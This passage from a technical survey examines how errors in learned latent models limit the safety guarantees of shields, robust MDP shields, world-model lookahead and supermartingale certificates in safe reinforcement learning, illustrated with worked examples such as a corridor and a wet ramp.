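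Experiments give some support for using the method as a practical warning signal. In six simulated tasks, the average penalty λv was larger than the difference in cost between the training environment and a modified test environment, though only barely in a task with a walking humanoid. In a racing task, the training simulators left out tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics, so no choice of their parameters could reproduce the test environment. *SPiDR* was still the only method compared that stayed within the cost limit. These results compare total costs, so they do not show that λv exceeds the transition error in every state.

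To tune λ, As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real system and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. Data from the real system then replace the theoretical constant, and the safety of the first attempt depends on whether the initial λ is large enough.

### Fresh data and whole runs

Any estimate of the error should use data that was not used in training. A model can fit chance patterns in its training sample, which makes its error on that sample look too small. Hoeffding's inequality also requires engineers to choose the model before they collect the test data. If they compare 100 models on the same test run and keep the best, they have to divide δ by 100. For ε = 0.0005 and δ = 0.05, this roughly doubles the number of steps needed, to 18 million. Alternatively, they can test the chosen model on a new run.

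Fresh data can also bound the violation probability without an estimate of the abstraction error. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) treats each whole run as one sample. The runs must be independent, but the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, so the mixing time doesn't matter.

Pantazis and Chong's method uses N recorded runs to compute a region for each time step, such as a ball or an ellipsoid, that contains most of the observed states. A tunable penalty controls the trade-off between making the regions smaller and leaving more unusual runs outside them. The method then counts the runs that leave a region or touch its boundary. It uses this count, N and a chosen confidence level to derive lower and upper bounds on the probability that a new run will leave the regions at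 any step. If the regions contain no unsafe state, the upper bound also applies to the probability that a new run reaches an unsafe state by the last recorded step.

The method needs no separate test set, because the count corrects for fitting the regions to the data. Pantazis and Chong also extend the guarantee to runs whose distribution has shifted by a limited Wasserstein distance since the data were collected. But the result applies only to the controller that produced the data.

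### From the average to the largest error

A precise estimate of the local loss can still miss a large error in the model. Suppose the agent spends 0.05 percent of its time in a region where the model is completely wrong. The global loss is then 1, but the region adds only 0.0005 to the local loss, which is no more than the inaccuracy that remains after 8.8 million steps. The average would therefore not reveal the problem, even though the agent would pass through the region about 4,400 times in that run. If the agent spent only one ten-millionth of its time there, the global loss would still be 1, and even 8.8 million independent samples would miss the region entirely with a probability of about 41 percent.

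A small average error limits how often large errors occur. By Markov's inequality, if the local loss is 0.001, the error can exceed 0.1 in at most 1 percent of steps, but those steps may all be next to the drop.

To certify the largest error, engineers need an assumption that connects the states they have tested to those they have not. They can assume that all real states with the same abstract state behave alike. Confidence intervals for each transition can then cover the whole model, if every abstract state and action occurs often enough in the data. Or they can assume that the error changes by at most K per unit of distance. If every state is within a distance r of a tested one, the largest error is then at most the largest tested error plus Kr. But in eight dimensions, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 on a unit cube has about 100 million points, and engineers must sample each point repeatedly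 for every action.

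## The states and policies under which the error is measured

Because the largest error is hard to certify, most guarantees for latent models rely on the local loss, which weights each state by how often one latent policy visits it. A good policy avoids dangerous states, so its data contain few examples of them, even though wrong predictions matter most there.

### Bounds for a single state

The averaged bound limits the mean gap between real and latent values to γL / (1 − γ), where L is the local loss. The mean is a sum of nonnegative terms, one for each state, so no single term can exceed it. If the policy spends a share ξ(s) of its time in state s, the gap in s is at most

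γL / ((1 − γ) ξ(s)).

If a robot is near a drop in one step out of 10,000, 1/ξ(s) is 10,000 there. At γ = 0.99, keeping the gap in that state below 0.05 would require a local loss of about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

Delgrange and colleagues prove a similar bound for two real states s and t that share an abstract state. Under the latent policy, the discounted violation probabilities of s and t differ by at most γL / (1 − γ) times (1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t)). If this bound is small, the embedding has not merged two states with very different risks, but the bound is small only if the policy visits both states often.

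In a continuous space, a single point usually has probability zero, so the bound is infinite, as *Deep SPI* points out. One can still bound the mean gap over a region, by dividing by the share of time spent there. One can also bound how often the gap is large. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds η during at most a share γL / ((1 − γ)η) of the policy's time. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.05, a loss of 0.000005 limits this share to 1 percent. *Deep SPI* contains a theorem of this type for pairs of states, but the large gaps may again all be near the drop.

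### The start of an episode

A limit on the violation probability usually applies from the initial state, which an episodic task visits regularly. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use this to bound the gap at the start of an episode. If an episode lasts N steps on average, the policy spends a share 1/N of its time in the reset state between episodes, and the bound is

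N L / (1 − γ).

For 200-step episodes and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of L is 20,000. A gap below 0.05 therefore requires a loss below 0.0000025. The published loss for LunarLander is 0.131, about 50,000 times that limit.

Confirming such a small loss would also take an enormous amount of data, because both L and the frequency of resets have to be estimated. For these episodes, a formula in a later version of the study, *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, requires about 300 billion transitions to reach an accuracy of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, even if the measured loss is 0.0000025.

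Much of this cost comes from the proof. It first bounds the errors in the values of all states together and then allows for the possibility that the whole error belongs to the initial state. The coupling argument for ε-bisimulation avoids this detour. At each step, the real run and the model run separate with a probability of at most the current abstraction error, and over an episode these errors add up to N × L on average. If the specification covers one episode, then

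true violation probability ≤ model violation probability + N L.

This bound needs no discounting. A gap below 0.05 now requires a loss of 0.00025, which is 100 times as large as before but still far below the published losses.

The same argument shows when errors in rare states are harmless. A robot that comes near the drop once in 10,000 steps does so about once in 50 episodes. Even if the model is completely wrong there, the error changes the violation probability of an episode by at most 0.02. Weighting each error by the number of visits is therefore reasonable for a fixed policy that starts in the usual way, but the weights become wrong when another policy goes to the drop more often.

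### How a shield changes the policy

A shield is meant to change the agent's behaviour, so data collected before it was added may no longer be representative. Suppose a delivery robot usually takes a steep path, and the shield blocks that path. The robot then uses a service ramp that hardly appears in the data. The ramp may also be unsafe, because the shield permits actions that the model rates as safe, even when the rating is wrong.

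*Deep SPI* gives an example of this selection effect. In the example, a policy rarely takes an action that leads to a region where every reward is negative. Because the data contain few visits to this region, the model can assign a reward of 20 to part of it with almost no effect on the average loss. The best policy in the model then always takes that action.

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) describe a related limitation of shielding in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, where they write that "interference with the trained policy might break its guarantees". The guarantee for the unshielded policy depends on the distribution of states that policy visits, and blocking even one action can change that distribution.

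A learning agent can also switch between the permitted policies after every update, and each policy has its own local loss. Averaging the loss over a mixture of these policies does not help much, because the agent may later settle on the policy with the largest error.

### Details that the abstract state omits

Compliant policies can also use information that latent policies do not have. For example, suppose a cleaning robot has to cross a ramp that is dry on 99 percent of the crossings in the data and wet on the rest, but both cases have the same abstract state. The robot slips with probability 0.2 when the ramp is wet and never slips when it is dry. The fitted model gives a single slip probability of 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002.

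A shield that tolerates a risk of 0.01 would permit the crossing. An agent following a latent policy cannot tell whether the ramp is wet, so if it crosses under the same conditions as before, its risk of slipping is 0.002 per crossing, as predicted. But an agent that also uses its camera image may see the puddles and earn its reward by mopping them up. It then crosses mainly when the ramp is wet, and its risk per crossing approaches 0.2, which is 100 times the predicted risk, even though every action complies with the shield.

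The local loss barely reflects the large abstraction error on the wet ramp. The error is 0.198 there and 0.002 on the dry ramp, but it averages only about 0.004 over the recorded crossings because about 1% of them are on the wet ramp.

A latent policy can run into the same problem if it changes its actions. In an example from *Deep SPI*, the agent reaches one state with probability 1 − ε and another with probability ε, and the embedding merges the two. A rarely used action earns 2 in the common state and −2/ε in the other. With ε = 0.01, these rewards are 2 and −200. The abstraction is adequate only while the policy almost never takes this action, because both states then have nearly the same value. If the agent discovers the reward of 2 and always takes the action, the action's average reward is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 200 = −0.02.

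### Using the largest error

The most direct remedy is to replace the local loss with the global loss ε, which does not depend on the policy. The coupling argument then covers every compliant policy, including those that use the full real state. While the real run and the model run agree, the model can copy the agent's action, which the shield permits in both. The model run therefore follows a compliant policy, so its violation probability is at most the shield's threshold p. The result is

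true violation probability ≤ p + εN,

where N is now an upper bound on the average episode length of any compliant policy. For p = 0.02 and N = 200, an error term of another 0.02 requires a global loss of 0.0001.

Merging states can prevent the global loss from falling below a certain level. When the wet and dry ramps share an abstract state, the loss stays at 0.1 or more until the engineers split that state, for example by adding a bit that records whether the ramp is wet.

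Estimating a global loss also requires enough samples of every state-action pair. *Deep SPI* explains why older methods for safe policy improvement, which use such global error limits, do not scale to images or other large inputs. Their proofs require a minimum number of samples for each pair, and this minimum grows with the number of pairs. In 2019 Laroche and colleagues proposed a partial solution: the agent changes its policy only for pairs with enough data and otherwise keeps the old policy. A shield could likewise permit new behaviour only where the model is well tested. This would help only if the old policy is already acceptably safe, and the number of samples required would still be impractical for large systems.

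### Density ratios

If the old and new policies visit similar states, the old loss still says something about the new policy. Let C be the largest ratio between the share of time that the new policy spends on a state and action and the share that the old policy spends on them:

C = max over s and a of ξ_new(s, a) / ξ_old(s, a).

Every error then carries at most C times its old weight, so

L_new ≤ C × L_old.

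In continuous spaces, the ratio is between probability densities. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such factors concentrability coefficients. The single-state bound is a special case, since a distribution that puts all its probability on s has a ratio of 1/ξ(s).

Suppose the cleaning robot makes as many crossings as before, but the ramp is now always wet. Wet crossings are 100 times as frequent, so C is at least 100. If C is exactly 100, the bound on the average error per crossing is about 0.4. The real error is 0.198, so the bound is correct but about twice as large as necessary. If the old data contained no wet crossings, C would be infinite.

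The ratio is hard to know in advance because small changes in a policy can accumulate. If each action becomes at most 10 percent more likely, a particular sequence of 50 actions can become 117 times as likely, and a sequence of 200 actions almost 200 million times as likely. The ratio between the stationary distributions is often much smaller, since many different sequences lead to the same state, but bounding it requires knowledge of the real transitions, which the engineers lack.

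The density ratio also has to refer to real states. The cleaning robot may cross the ramp as often as before and take the same actions there, so that its behaviour is unchanged in terms of abstract states. A ratio computed from the abstract states would then be 1, although the true ratio is 100.

### Limiting each policy update

*Deep SPI* avoids estimating the density ratio by restricting how far the policy can move in one update. Let D be the largest factor by which the probability of any action increases in any state. After t steps, the probability of a sequence can have grown by Dᵗ, but discounting reduces its weight by γᵗ. The sum of these factors stays finite only if γD is below 1. The theorem therefore requires D < 1/γ and bounds the gap between the real and latent returns of the new policy by

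N (L_R / γ + K L_P) / (1/D − γ).

Here N is the average episode length under the old policy, L_R and L_P are the reward and transition losses measured on data from that policy, and K is the Lipschitz constant of the latent value function. The theorem assumes that the new policy is a latent policy, that γ > ½, and that γK_P < 1, where K_P is the Lipschitz constant of the latent transitions under the new policy.

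At γ = 0.99, no action may become more than about 1 percent more likely in a single update. The factor 1 / (1/D − γ) is 100 if the policy does not change (D = 1), 199 if D = 1.005, and 10,100 if D = 1.01. With D = 1.005, episodes of 200 steps, K = 1 and an exact reward model, a gap below 0.05 requires a transition loss below about 0.0000013.

A second theorem shows that if the embedding stays fixed during a policy update, the real improvement is at least the improvement predicted by the model minus an error term. This term is the sum of the model's errors for the old and new policies. An update is guaranteed to help only if the predicted improvement is larger than the error term.

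Large changes therefore take many updates, with new data for each one. Raising the probability of an action from 0.001 to 0.5 takes more than 600 updates of 1 percent. This helps safety, because the agent collects data about the new behaviour while it is still rare. But a shield usually changes the policy all at once.

A shield that blocks an action breaks the conditions of the theorem, which require the old and new policies to give positive probability to the same actions. It also often raises the probabilities of the other actions by more than the theorem allows. If the old policy chose the blocked action with probability q and the shield rescales the remaining probabilities, each grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − q), which is below the theorem's limit of 1/γ only if q < 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the shield could block only actions that the agent took less than 1 percent of the time. A shield that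 starts by making dangerous actions slightly less likely would fit the theorem better, but it would not enforce its threshold until much later.

The practical algorithm does not strictly enforce the limit on D either. It uses PPO's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability beyond a chosen range. At γ = 0.99, the theorem requires a range of about 1 percent, whereas PPO commonly uses 10 to 20 percent. The algorithm also includes the prediction losses in the clipped objective, because changing the embedding can change the policy's actions even if the policy network stays the same.

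A maze experiment shows that this combination can prevent the abstraction from merging states that need different actions. The agent saw the maze as raw pixels and had to pass through one of two similar corridors. At the end, moving up brought a large reward in the common corridor and a large penalty in the rare one, while moving right was always safe. Ordinary PPO gave the two final cells almost the same representation and learned to move right in both, for a return of about 4.8. The algorithm from *Deep SPI* gave them distinct representations and learned the correct action for each, for a return of about 8. The experiment measured reward in a toy environment and did not test a limit on violations.

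### Measuring the error under the shielded agent

Engineers can also run the shielded agent and measure the model's error on the states that it actually visits. This handles policies that use omitted details, provided the comparison is with the shield's threshold instead of one latent policy. By the same coupling argument as for the global loss, a compliant policy π satisfies

true violation probability ≤ p + N_π L_π,

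where N_π is its average episode length in the real system and L_π is the average abstraction error along its real runs. For example, suppose the cleaning robot makes one crossing per episode, always on a wet ramp, and the model is exact elsewhere. The model's risk is 0.002 and the total error per episode is 0.198, so the bound is 0.2, which is the true risk.

The data must come from the policy that the engineers want to certify. If the agent continues to learn, L_π may change with every update. If the engineers use the new data to improve the model, the shield changes too, which changes the agent's behaviour. They can repeat this until the policy stabilises, but a final test must then use fresh data, with the agent, the model and the shield all fixed.

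This method therefore gives no guarantee while the agent collects the data. Engineers need a simulator, human supervision or a more cautious shield to make that period safe. The usual estimator also overestimates L_π because it counts ordinary randomness as error, so direct testing is still better for a fixed policy and a single specification.

### Reusing guarantees from room to room

Delgrange and colleagues study a more limited change of policy in their work on hierarchical controllers. An agent has to reach a distant room in a building while avoiding moving adversaries. The engineers know the building's map but can access the dynamics inside each room only through a simulator. For each direction, the agent learns a latent policy for leaving a room through the exit in that direction. A planner then chooses which policy to use in each room, based on success probabilities from the latent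 models.

The policies inside the rooms stay fixed, but the planner changes the states in which they start. In training, the agent's entry position is drawn uniformly from the possible entry positions. In the complete building, the planner's earlier choices determine which door the agent uses and where the adversaries are when it enters. An agent that always enters from above or below on its way to the right-hand exit may never visit some parts of the room that were visited often in training. In the worst case, the loss in the complete building can be unrelated to the losses measured in the separate rooms.

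Delgrange and colleagues prove that the room losses remain useful if training covers all the states that the agent can reach under the planner. The loss of the whole controller is then at most

L_I + (κ / c) × average room loss.

The entrance loss L_I measures how well the model predicts the abstract state in which the agent enters a room. It is an average over rooms and directions, weighted by how often the planner uses each combination. The quantity c is the smallest share of time, across all rooms and directions, in which the agent neither leaves the room nor resets. The factor κ corrects for the change in entrance states between training and the complete building. If the same entrance states are possible in both, κ can be the largest ratio between their probabilities in the two settings, with the larger probability as the numerator, raised to the power of the number of states.

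That exponent makes the general formula useless for realistic rooms. With 1,000 states, κ is about 21,000 if the largest ratio is 1.01 and about 10⁴¹ if it is 1.1. Bounding the error in the success probability from the start then requires multiplying the loss by the average episode length and by 1 / (1 − γ). *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange et al.) describes its bounds as "quite conservative".

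Calculating the error directly for each room visit avoids the exponent. The expected total error during one visit is an average over the entrance states. If the policy and the room's dynamics stay the same, and no entrance state is more than r times as likely as in training, this total is at most r times its training value. For a route through five rooms with 20 steps in each and r = 1.1, the room errors add up to at most 110 times the average room loss. Keeping the error term to 0.02 then requires an average room loss of about 0.0002, even if the model predicts the entrances perfectly.

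The measured losses were much higher. In rooms of 20 by 20 cells, they were 0.50 for the policy that leaves to the right, 0.78 for left, 0.50 for up and 0.48 for down. These upper estimates include some of the adversaries' random movement. Even so, they give no useful guarantee for the complete building, with or without the exponent.

The experiments are more encouraging about the controllers themselves. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent trained on the whole building failed to learn the task, even with extra rewards for approaching the goal. Delgrange and colleagues trained four room policies in a building with 9 rooms and 11 adversaries, then reused them in larger buildings. The table shows their results at γ = 0.99, with observed values averaged over 30 runs. An agent loses a life when it meets an adversary or runs out of time, and fails when it has no lives left.

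| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Observed success rate | Observed discounted success | Predicted discounted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.138 |
| 9 | 3 | 11 | 0.70 | 0.010 | 0.434 |
| 25 | 3 | 23 | 0.49 | 0.0078 | 0.176 |
| 25 | 5 | 23 | 0.57 | 0.0083 | 0.346 |
| 49 | 7 | 47 | 0.027 | 0.0000056 | 0.0042 |

Each prediction is a discounted value, so it should be compared with the observed discounted success. It is too high in every row, by a factor of 1.8 in the first, between 22 and 44 in the next three, and about 760 in the last. Delgrange and colleagues consider the predictions close to the observed values, and each one does lie between the observed discounted success and the observed success rate. But this is a weak test, since any number between 0.01 and 0.70 would pass in the second row.

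Some of this difference may reflect speed rather than safety. In the second row, an observed success rate of 0.70 and a discounted value of 0.010 correspond to reaching the goal after roughly 420 steps. An agent that always succeeded after about 83 steps would achieve the predicted value of 0.434. The model therefore greatly underestimated the time needed, but the table gives no undiscounted prediction to show whether it also underestimated the risk of failure.

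Reusing the room policies without retraining them worked reasonably well with 25 rooms and 23 adversaries, where the controller reached the goal in about half of the runs. With 49 rooms and 47 adversaries, the controller succeeded in fewer than 3 percent of runs, even though the agent had seven lives.

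## Shields that stay safe over a set of possible models

A shield has to work before anyone can measure the model's error under the shielded agent, and it has to keep every policy that obeys it safe. Engineers can reserve part of the permitted risk for model error or compute the shield against every model consistent with the data. Either way, they need to bound the error for every abstract state and action, not just on average.

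### Tightening the threshold

If the shield keeps the violation probability in the model at or below p′, the coupling bound for compliant policies limits the true one to p′ + εN. Here ε is again the global loss, and N is the largest expected number of steps until a run is decided, over all compliant policies in the model. To guarantee p in the true system, engineers therefore set the threshold on the model to

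p′ = p − εN.

In the corridor, ε is 0.002 and N is 10, so p = 0.03 requires a threshold of 0.01 on the model. The model's risk is exactly 0.01, so the robot may enter, and its true risk of 0.03 is just within the limit. For p = 0.02, the tightened threshold is 0, and the shield now correctly keeps the robot out, since the true risk exceeds 0.02.

The worst expected duration can be much longer than the typical one. Suppose the robot may also crawl, which makes both falling and exiting the corridor five times less likely at each step. A crawl lasts 50 steps on average, so εN rises to 0.1, and tightening can no longer guarantee any p below 0.1. But the model may be more accurate for crawling. If its error per crawling step is only 0.0004, the errors over a whole crawl still add up to 0.02 on average. Engineers can therefore subtract the largest expected sum of errors instead of εN. A model checker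 can compute this sum as a maximum total reward, with each action's error as its reward.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, error times expected duration, for learned sets of models. Their general formula for the worst expected duration uses only the number of states and the smallest transition probability. For the corridor with a two-state automaton, it gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ steps instead of 10, so it is better to compute the duration on the model itself when tightening a threshold.

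### Computing the shield against every possible model

Tightening subtracts each error in full from p, as if every misprediction could cause a violation. In the earlier example of two corridors with risks of 0.01 and 0.02, the model predicts that the robot goes left with probability 0.5, and its error is 0.1. Tightening would lower p by 0.1, although the real risk is only 0.001 higher than the predicted 0.015. If engineers know that the two corridors are the only possible next states, they can instead consider every model within 0.1 of the learned one. In the worst of these models, the robot goes right with probability 0.6, which gives a risk of 0.016, so a shield with p = 0.02 can permit the action.

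A robust MDP represents a set of possible models by assigning each state and action a set of possible next-state distributions. The analysis treats it as a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks a distribution from the set, possibly a different one each time. The real system's probabilities do not change from step to step, so the result is conservative.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build the sets from Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact confidence intervals for a proportion. Each transition's interval has at most a τ chance of missing the true probability. With ψ transitions, the chance that all the intervals contain their true probabilities is at least 1 − ψτ. The table applies this to the corridor with an overall confidence of 0.95, three transitions, and observed frequencies that happen to equal the true probabilities.

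| Samples in the corridor | Highest plausible chance of falling | Lowest plausible chance of exiting | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.076 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.0046 | 0.090 | 0.049 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0031 | 0.096 | 0.032 |

The worst-case risk approaches the true value of 0.03 from above, at a rate that depends on the type of interval. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses Hoeffding's inequality for simplicity, which gives every transition from the corridor the same margin, however rare the transition is. With 10,000 samples, this margin is about 0.015, five times the probability of falling, and the worst-case risk is 0.18.

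These intervals cannot rule out a leak at the exit, which would again raise the risk over an unlimited run to 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that engineers know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every transition that exists. Under the second assumption, enough samples can show that no transition has been missed. For the three-state corridor model with one action and a minimum probability of 0.0001, this takes about 59,000 steps at the exit without a leak.

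### Spending a violation budget

The shield itself extends the risk budgets that Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall had developed for known models. It starts from a worst-case value function β, which is 1 in unsafe states and elsewhere satisfies

β(s) = min over actions a of max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) β(s′),

where P(s, a) is now a set of distributions. β(s) is the smallest violation probability that the agent can guarantee from s against the worst model. Any larger function that still bounds its own right-hand side also works, so the computation need not be exact.

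As with known models, a run begins with a budget of p. Along with its probability distribution over actions, the agent chooses a budget v(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every possible next state. If the current budget is y, the shield allows the choice only if

average over the agent's choices (a, v) of [max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) v(s′)] ≤ y.

Because the condition applies to the average, the agent can use a dangerous action some of the time. Suppose a steep path has a worst-case risk of 0.05 and a flat one has none. With a budget of 0.02, the agent may take the steep path with probability 0.4.

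If the true distribution is in the set, the expected next budget under it is at most the worst-case expectation, so the argument for known models still works. Every compliant policy therefore has a violation probability of at most p.

Letting the agent choose a separate budget for every next state makes learning difficult, so in their implementation Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let it pick two actions and a mixing ratio. A program then raises all the minimum budgets β(s′) by the same margin, as far as y allows. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) compared the earlier budget shield with a simpler one that gives each step its own risk limit. Both shields had exact models and met their safety limits within measurement error. The simpler shield earned more reward in all four environments, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a gridworld with a required safety probability of 0.99.

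### What the embedding has to preserve

The soundness theorem for unknown systems requires correct intervals and an embedding that is an exact bisimulation and merges only states with the same available actions. The only remaining error then comes from the finite sample. In the Pacman experiments, the embedding meets these requirements by construction. The shield ignores the coins, which have up to 2²⁸ arrangements, because they affect neither Pacman's movements nor the ghost's. This leaves 4,624 abstract states.

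A neural encoder does not guarantee this, and if merged states behave differently, pooled samples can only be used to estimate their average behavior. The proof would still work under the weaker condition that each set contains the distributions of all real states that map to its abstract state. For a latent MDP, the set of all distributions within the global loss of the model's prediction meets this condition.

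### Model error costs reward

The size of the sets does not appear in the safety guarantee. It matters for the reward. Let η be the largest total variation distance between the true distribution and any member of its set. Suppose some policy keeps the worst-case risk at least κ below p, and let H be the worst expected time to a decision. If the total reward always lies between −B and B, the shield costs at most 2Br compared with the best safe policy, where

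r = ηH / (κ + ηH),

plus a term that vanishes when β is exact. To derive this, take the best policy that is safe in the true system. Against the worst model, its risk may be as high as p + ηH. If the agent decides at the start, with probability r, to follow the very cautious policy for the whole run, the average worst-case risk falls back to p. The resulting mixture is safe for every model in the set. With κ = 0.01 and H = 10, an η of 0.001 gives r = 0.5, which means a possible loss of half the range of returns. An η of 0.0001 reduces this to 9 percent.

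This result also requires that every model in the set have the same possible transitions and that the sequence of abstract states and actions determine the real states. The second condition fails in one of the six test environments, where the shield ignores a randomly changing data buffer. The shield is still sound there, but the theorem no longer bounds the lost reward.

The safety guarantee assumes that each set contains the true distribution. If some sets miss it but it is always within ε of a member of its set, the coupling argument still bounds the violation probability by p + εN. Engineers could tighten the threshold to account for the extra εN.

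### Results with learned sets

The experiments covered two variants each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs, and Pacman. Shields based on point estimates often missed the required safety probability, while the robust shields reached it wherever they could be computed. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples gave sets of possible models so wide that no robust shield existed. With more data, the rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield built from the true probabilities.

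Four of the six environments had lenient requirements, allowing a violation in up to half of all runs. In one of the streaming tasks, the specification limits how often the agent uses a fast mode. That count depends only on the agent's own choices, so a wrong estimate could have little effect. The limits were stricter in Pacman, at 5 percent, and in a gridworld task, at 1 percent. In the gridworld task, an agent that hits a bomb has to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more.

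For these two, 15 evaluation episodes on each of three seeds are too few to confirm that the limit is met. A shield with a violation rate of 3 percent, three times the limit in the gridworld task, would complete 45 episodes without a violation about a quarter of the time. Confirming a rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 299 episodes without a violation. Three seeds also provide little evidence about whether the learned sets reach their stated confidence of 0.95. The evidence for the robust shields therefore comes mainly from the proof.

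The data requirement is also large. At the largest sample size, 20,000 samples per state-action pair, the Pacman abstraction needs about 92 million samples for each available action. The simulator must also be able to start from any abstract state.

### Collecting the data under a shield

Without such a simulator, the agent has to gather the data while it acts. Brorholt and colleagues estimate intervals from the agent's experience and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. A pessimistic shield can block its own improvement, because a rarely tried action has a wide interval and so looks dangerous. When the agent could explore only permitted actions, it stopped trying new ones after the shield had found one acceptable route. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent take a random action, permitted or not, in 5 percent of steps, which gives up the guarantee during training.

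A model checker computed the violation probabilities of the final policies, so these figures are not estimates from a small number of episodes. With the standard settings and a threshold of 5 percent, the violation probability was on average 4.5 percent or less in four environments and 8.3 percent in a task where one aircraft has to avoid another. In the aircraft task, the shield mostly found no action that met the threshold and fell back on the least dangerous ones. The standard intervals also carry no statistical guarantee, and the per-state threshold does not account for past risk, so a figure above 5 percent does not contradict any theorem.

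*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* works with a fixed set of recorded runs. It proves, with a confidence of 0.9 in the experiments, that every permitted action leaves some continuation with a risk of at most θ, though the agent may choose a different one. In a Pacman task with about 118,000 states, the worst 1 percent of runs with the shield earned more than the average run without it. This comparison measures reward, which includes a penalty for unsafe states, rather than the probability of a violation.

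### Looking ahead in a world model

For video games and camera images, nobody can list the abstract states or sample each one. Some shields instead simulate what may happen next using a world model, a neural network that predicts future observations in compressed form. An early version, latent shielding, simulates 15 steps ahead and classifies each predicted state as safe or unsafe. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the classifier with a predicted cost. It also trains a separate backup policy to avoid violations and adds safety critics, networks that estimate costs beyond the simulated steps.

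*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) develops this method further and adds a guarantee. When the agent proposes an action, the shield simulates 512 futures of 15 steps each, and the critics extend the check to 30 steps. The shield aims to keep the probability of a violation over those 30 steps to at most Δ = 0.1. To allow for an estimation error of ε = 0.09, it accepts the action only if at least 99 percent of the simulated futures are safe, which is another use of threshold tightening. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

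The theorem assumes that the model's total variation error is at most ε/n in every state, where n is the number of steps. With these settings, ε/n is 0.003. The theorem's sample size allows for a sampling error of ε/2, so if total variation is defined as half the sum of the absolute differences, the model error must be at most half as large, 0.0015. By comparison, Delgrange and colleagues published a lowest transition loss of 0.131 for their latent models. For a small gridworld with four actions and four possible next states, the sample bound of Goodall and Belardinelli requires about 11 million tries of each action in each state to reach an error of 0.003. They did not measure the error of their Atari models.

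The number of simulated futures is also low for the stated tolerance. By the theorem's formula, 512 samples give about 75 percent confidence for each check, and 95 percent confidence would require 911. The theorem concerns fully simulated runs, so using the safety critics requires the further assumption that their cost estimates are accurate. Each check covers only the next 30 steps of the current policy, and the backup policy has no guarantee of its own.

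Over 10 million training steps in each of five Atari games, the method reduced violations by 21 percent (Enduro) to 97 percent (Kung Fu Master) compared with the same agent without a shield. The best scores were similar or higher. In Enduro, the shielded agent still committed 132,147 violations, about one every 76 steps, and two standard agents without shields committed fewer. Each result comes from a single training run.

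*RECREG* makes a similar assumption about the model. Its shield accepts an action only if following the backup policy afterwards keeps the risk below a per-step limit. The model's error must be at most this limit divided by the look-ahead horizon. If a 100-step episode may carry a total risk of 0.01, split equally across steps, the limit is 0.0001. With a horizon of ten steps, the model's error must then be at most 0.00001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of visits required for each state-action pair is 10¹⁰ multiplied by the number of states. For its version with a world model, *RECREG* assumes that the model is accurate enough instead of proving that training makes it so.

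A shield that looks ahead also needs a horizon long enough to reach the danger. *RECREG* assumes that a suitable horizon exists and treats its length as a setting to tune. In one environment that Brorholt and colleagues tested, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one, then follows its choice for 100 steps. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, it let the agent take the dangerous road, and the final policy violated safety in 40.1 percent of episodes, the same rate as without a shield. With a horizon of 100 steps, the rate was 0. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the rate fell gradually, from 47.1 percent with a horizon of 6 steps to 13.2 percent with 50 and 1.5 percent with 200.

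## Certificates that leave room for model error

A robust shield computes the worst violation probability over a set of models. Engineers can also prove safety without computing probabilities by using a certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state. The certificate must satisfy a condition on how that number changes in one step. If the condition holds in every relevant state, it proves a property of the entire run. Certificates suit learned models because the condition is an inequality. If the model satisfies it with a margin, the real system also satisfies it as long as the model error is small enough.

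### A certificate for the corridor

For a safety specification in a random system, we need a nonnegative function V that is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Its expected value after one step must never exceed its current value. A process with this property is called a supermartingale. If we stop each run as soon as it becomes unsafe, the expected value of V never rises above V(s₀), its value in the initial state. V is at least 1 where an unsafe run stops, so the violation probability is at most V(s₀).

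In the corridor example, let V be 1 for "fallen", 0 for the safe exit and 0.01 for the corridor, which is the exact risk in the model. The model's expected next value from the corridor is 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01, so the condition holds with no slack. In the true system the expected next value is 0.012, which exceeds 0.01, so the proof fails. If we raise the corridor's value to 0.03, the model's expected next value is 0.028, which leaves a slack of 0.002. The true expected next value is then exactly 0.03, so the condition still holds and the true risk is at most 0.03.

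If V lies between 0 and B, a total variation error of ε shifts its expected next value by at most Bε, so a slack of Bε is always enough. In the corridor, B is 1 and ε is 0.002.

The same rule gives a shield that permits an action only if the model's expected next value plus Bε is at most the current value. Every policy that complies with the shield then has a violation probability of at most V(s₀), even if it uses details that the abstract state omits. But ε has to be valid for every permitted action in every real state, as with the global loss.

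The exit has no slack, because V is 0 there and cannot fall. If the real exit leaks with probability 0.0001 per step, as in the earlier example, no choice of V below 1 works. A weaker certificate covers a limited time. If the expected value of V can rise by at most c per step, the probability of a violation within k steps is at most V(s₀) + ck. With V(s₀) = 0.03 and the leak giving c = 0.0001, the bound for 100 steps is 0.03 + 100 × 0.0001 = 0.04.

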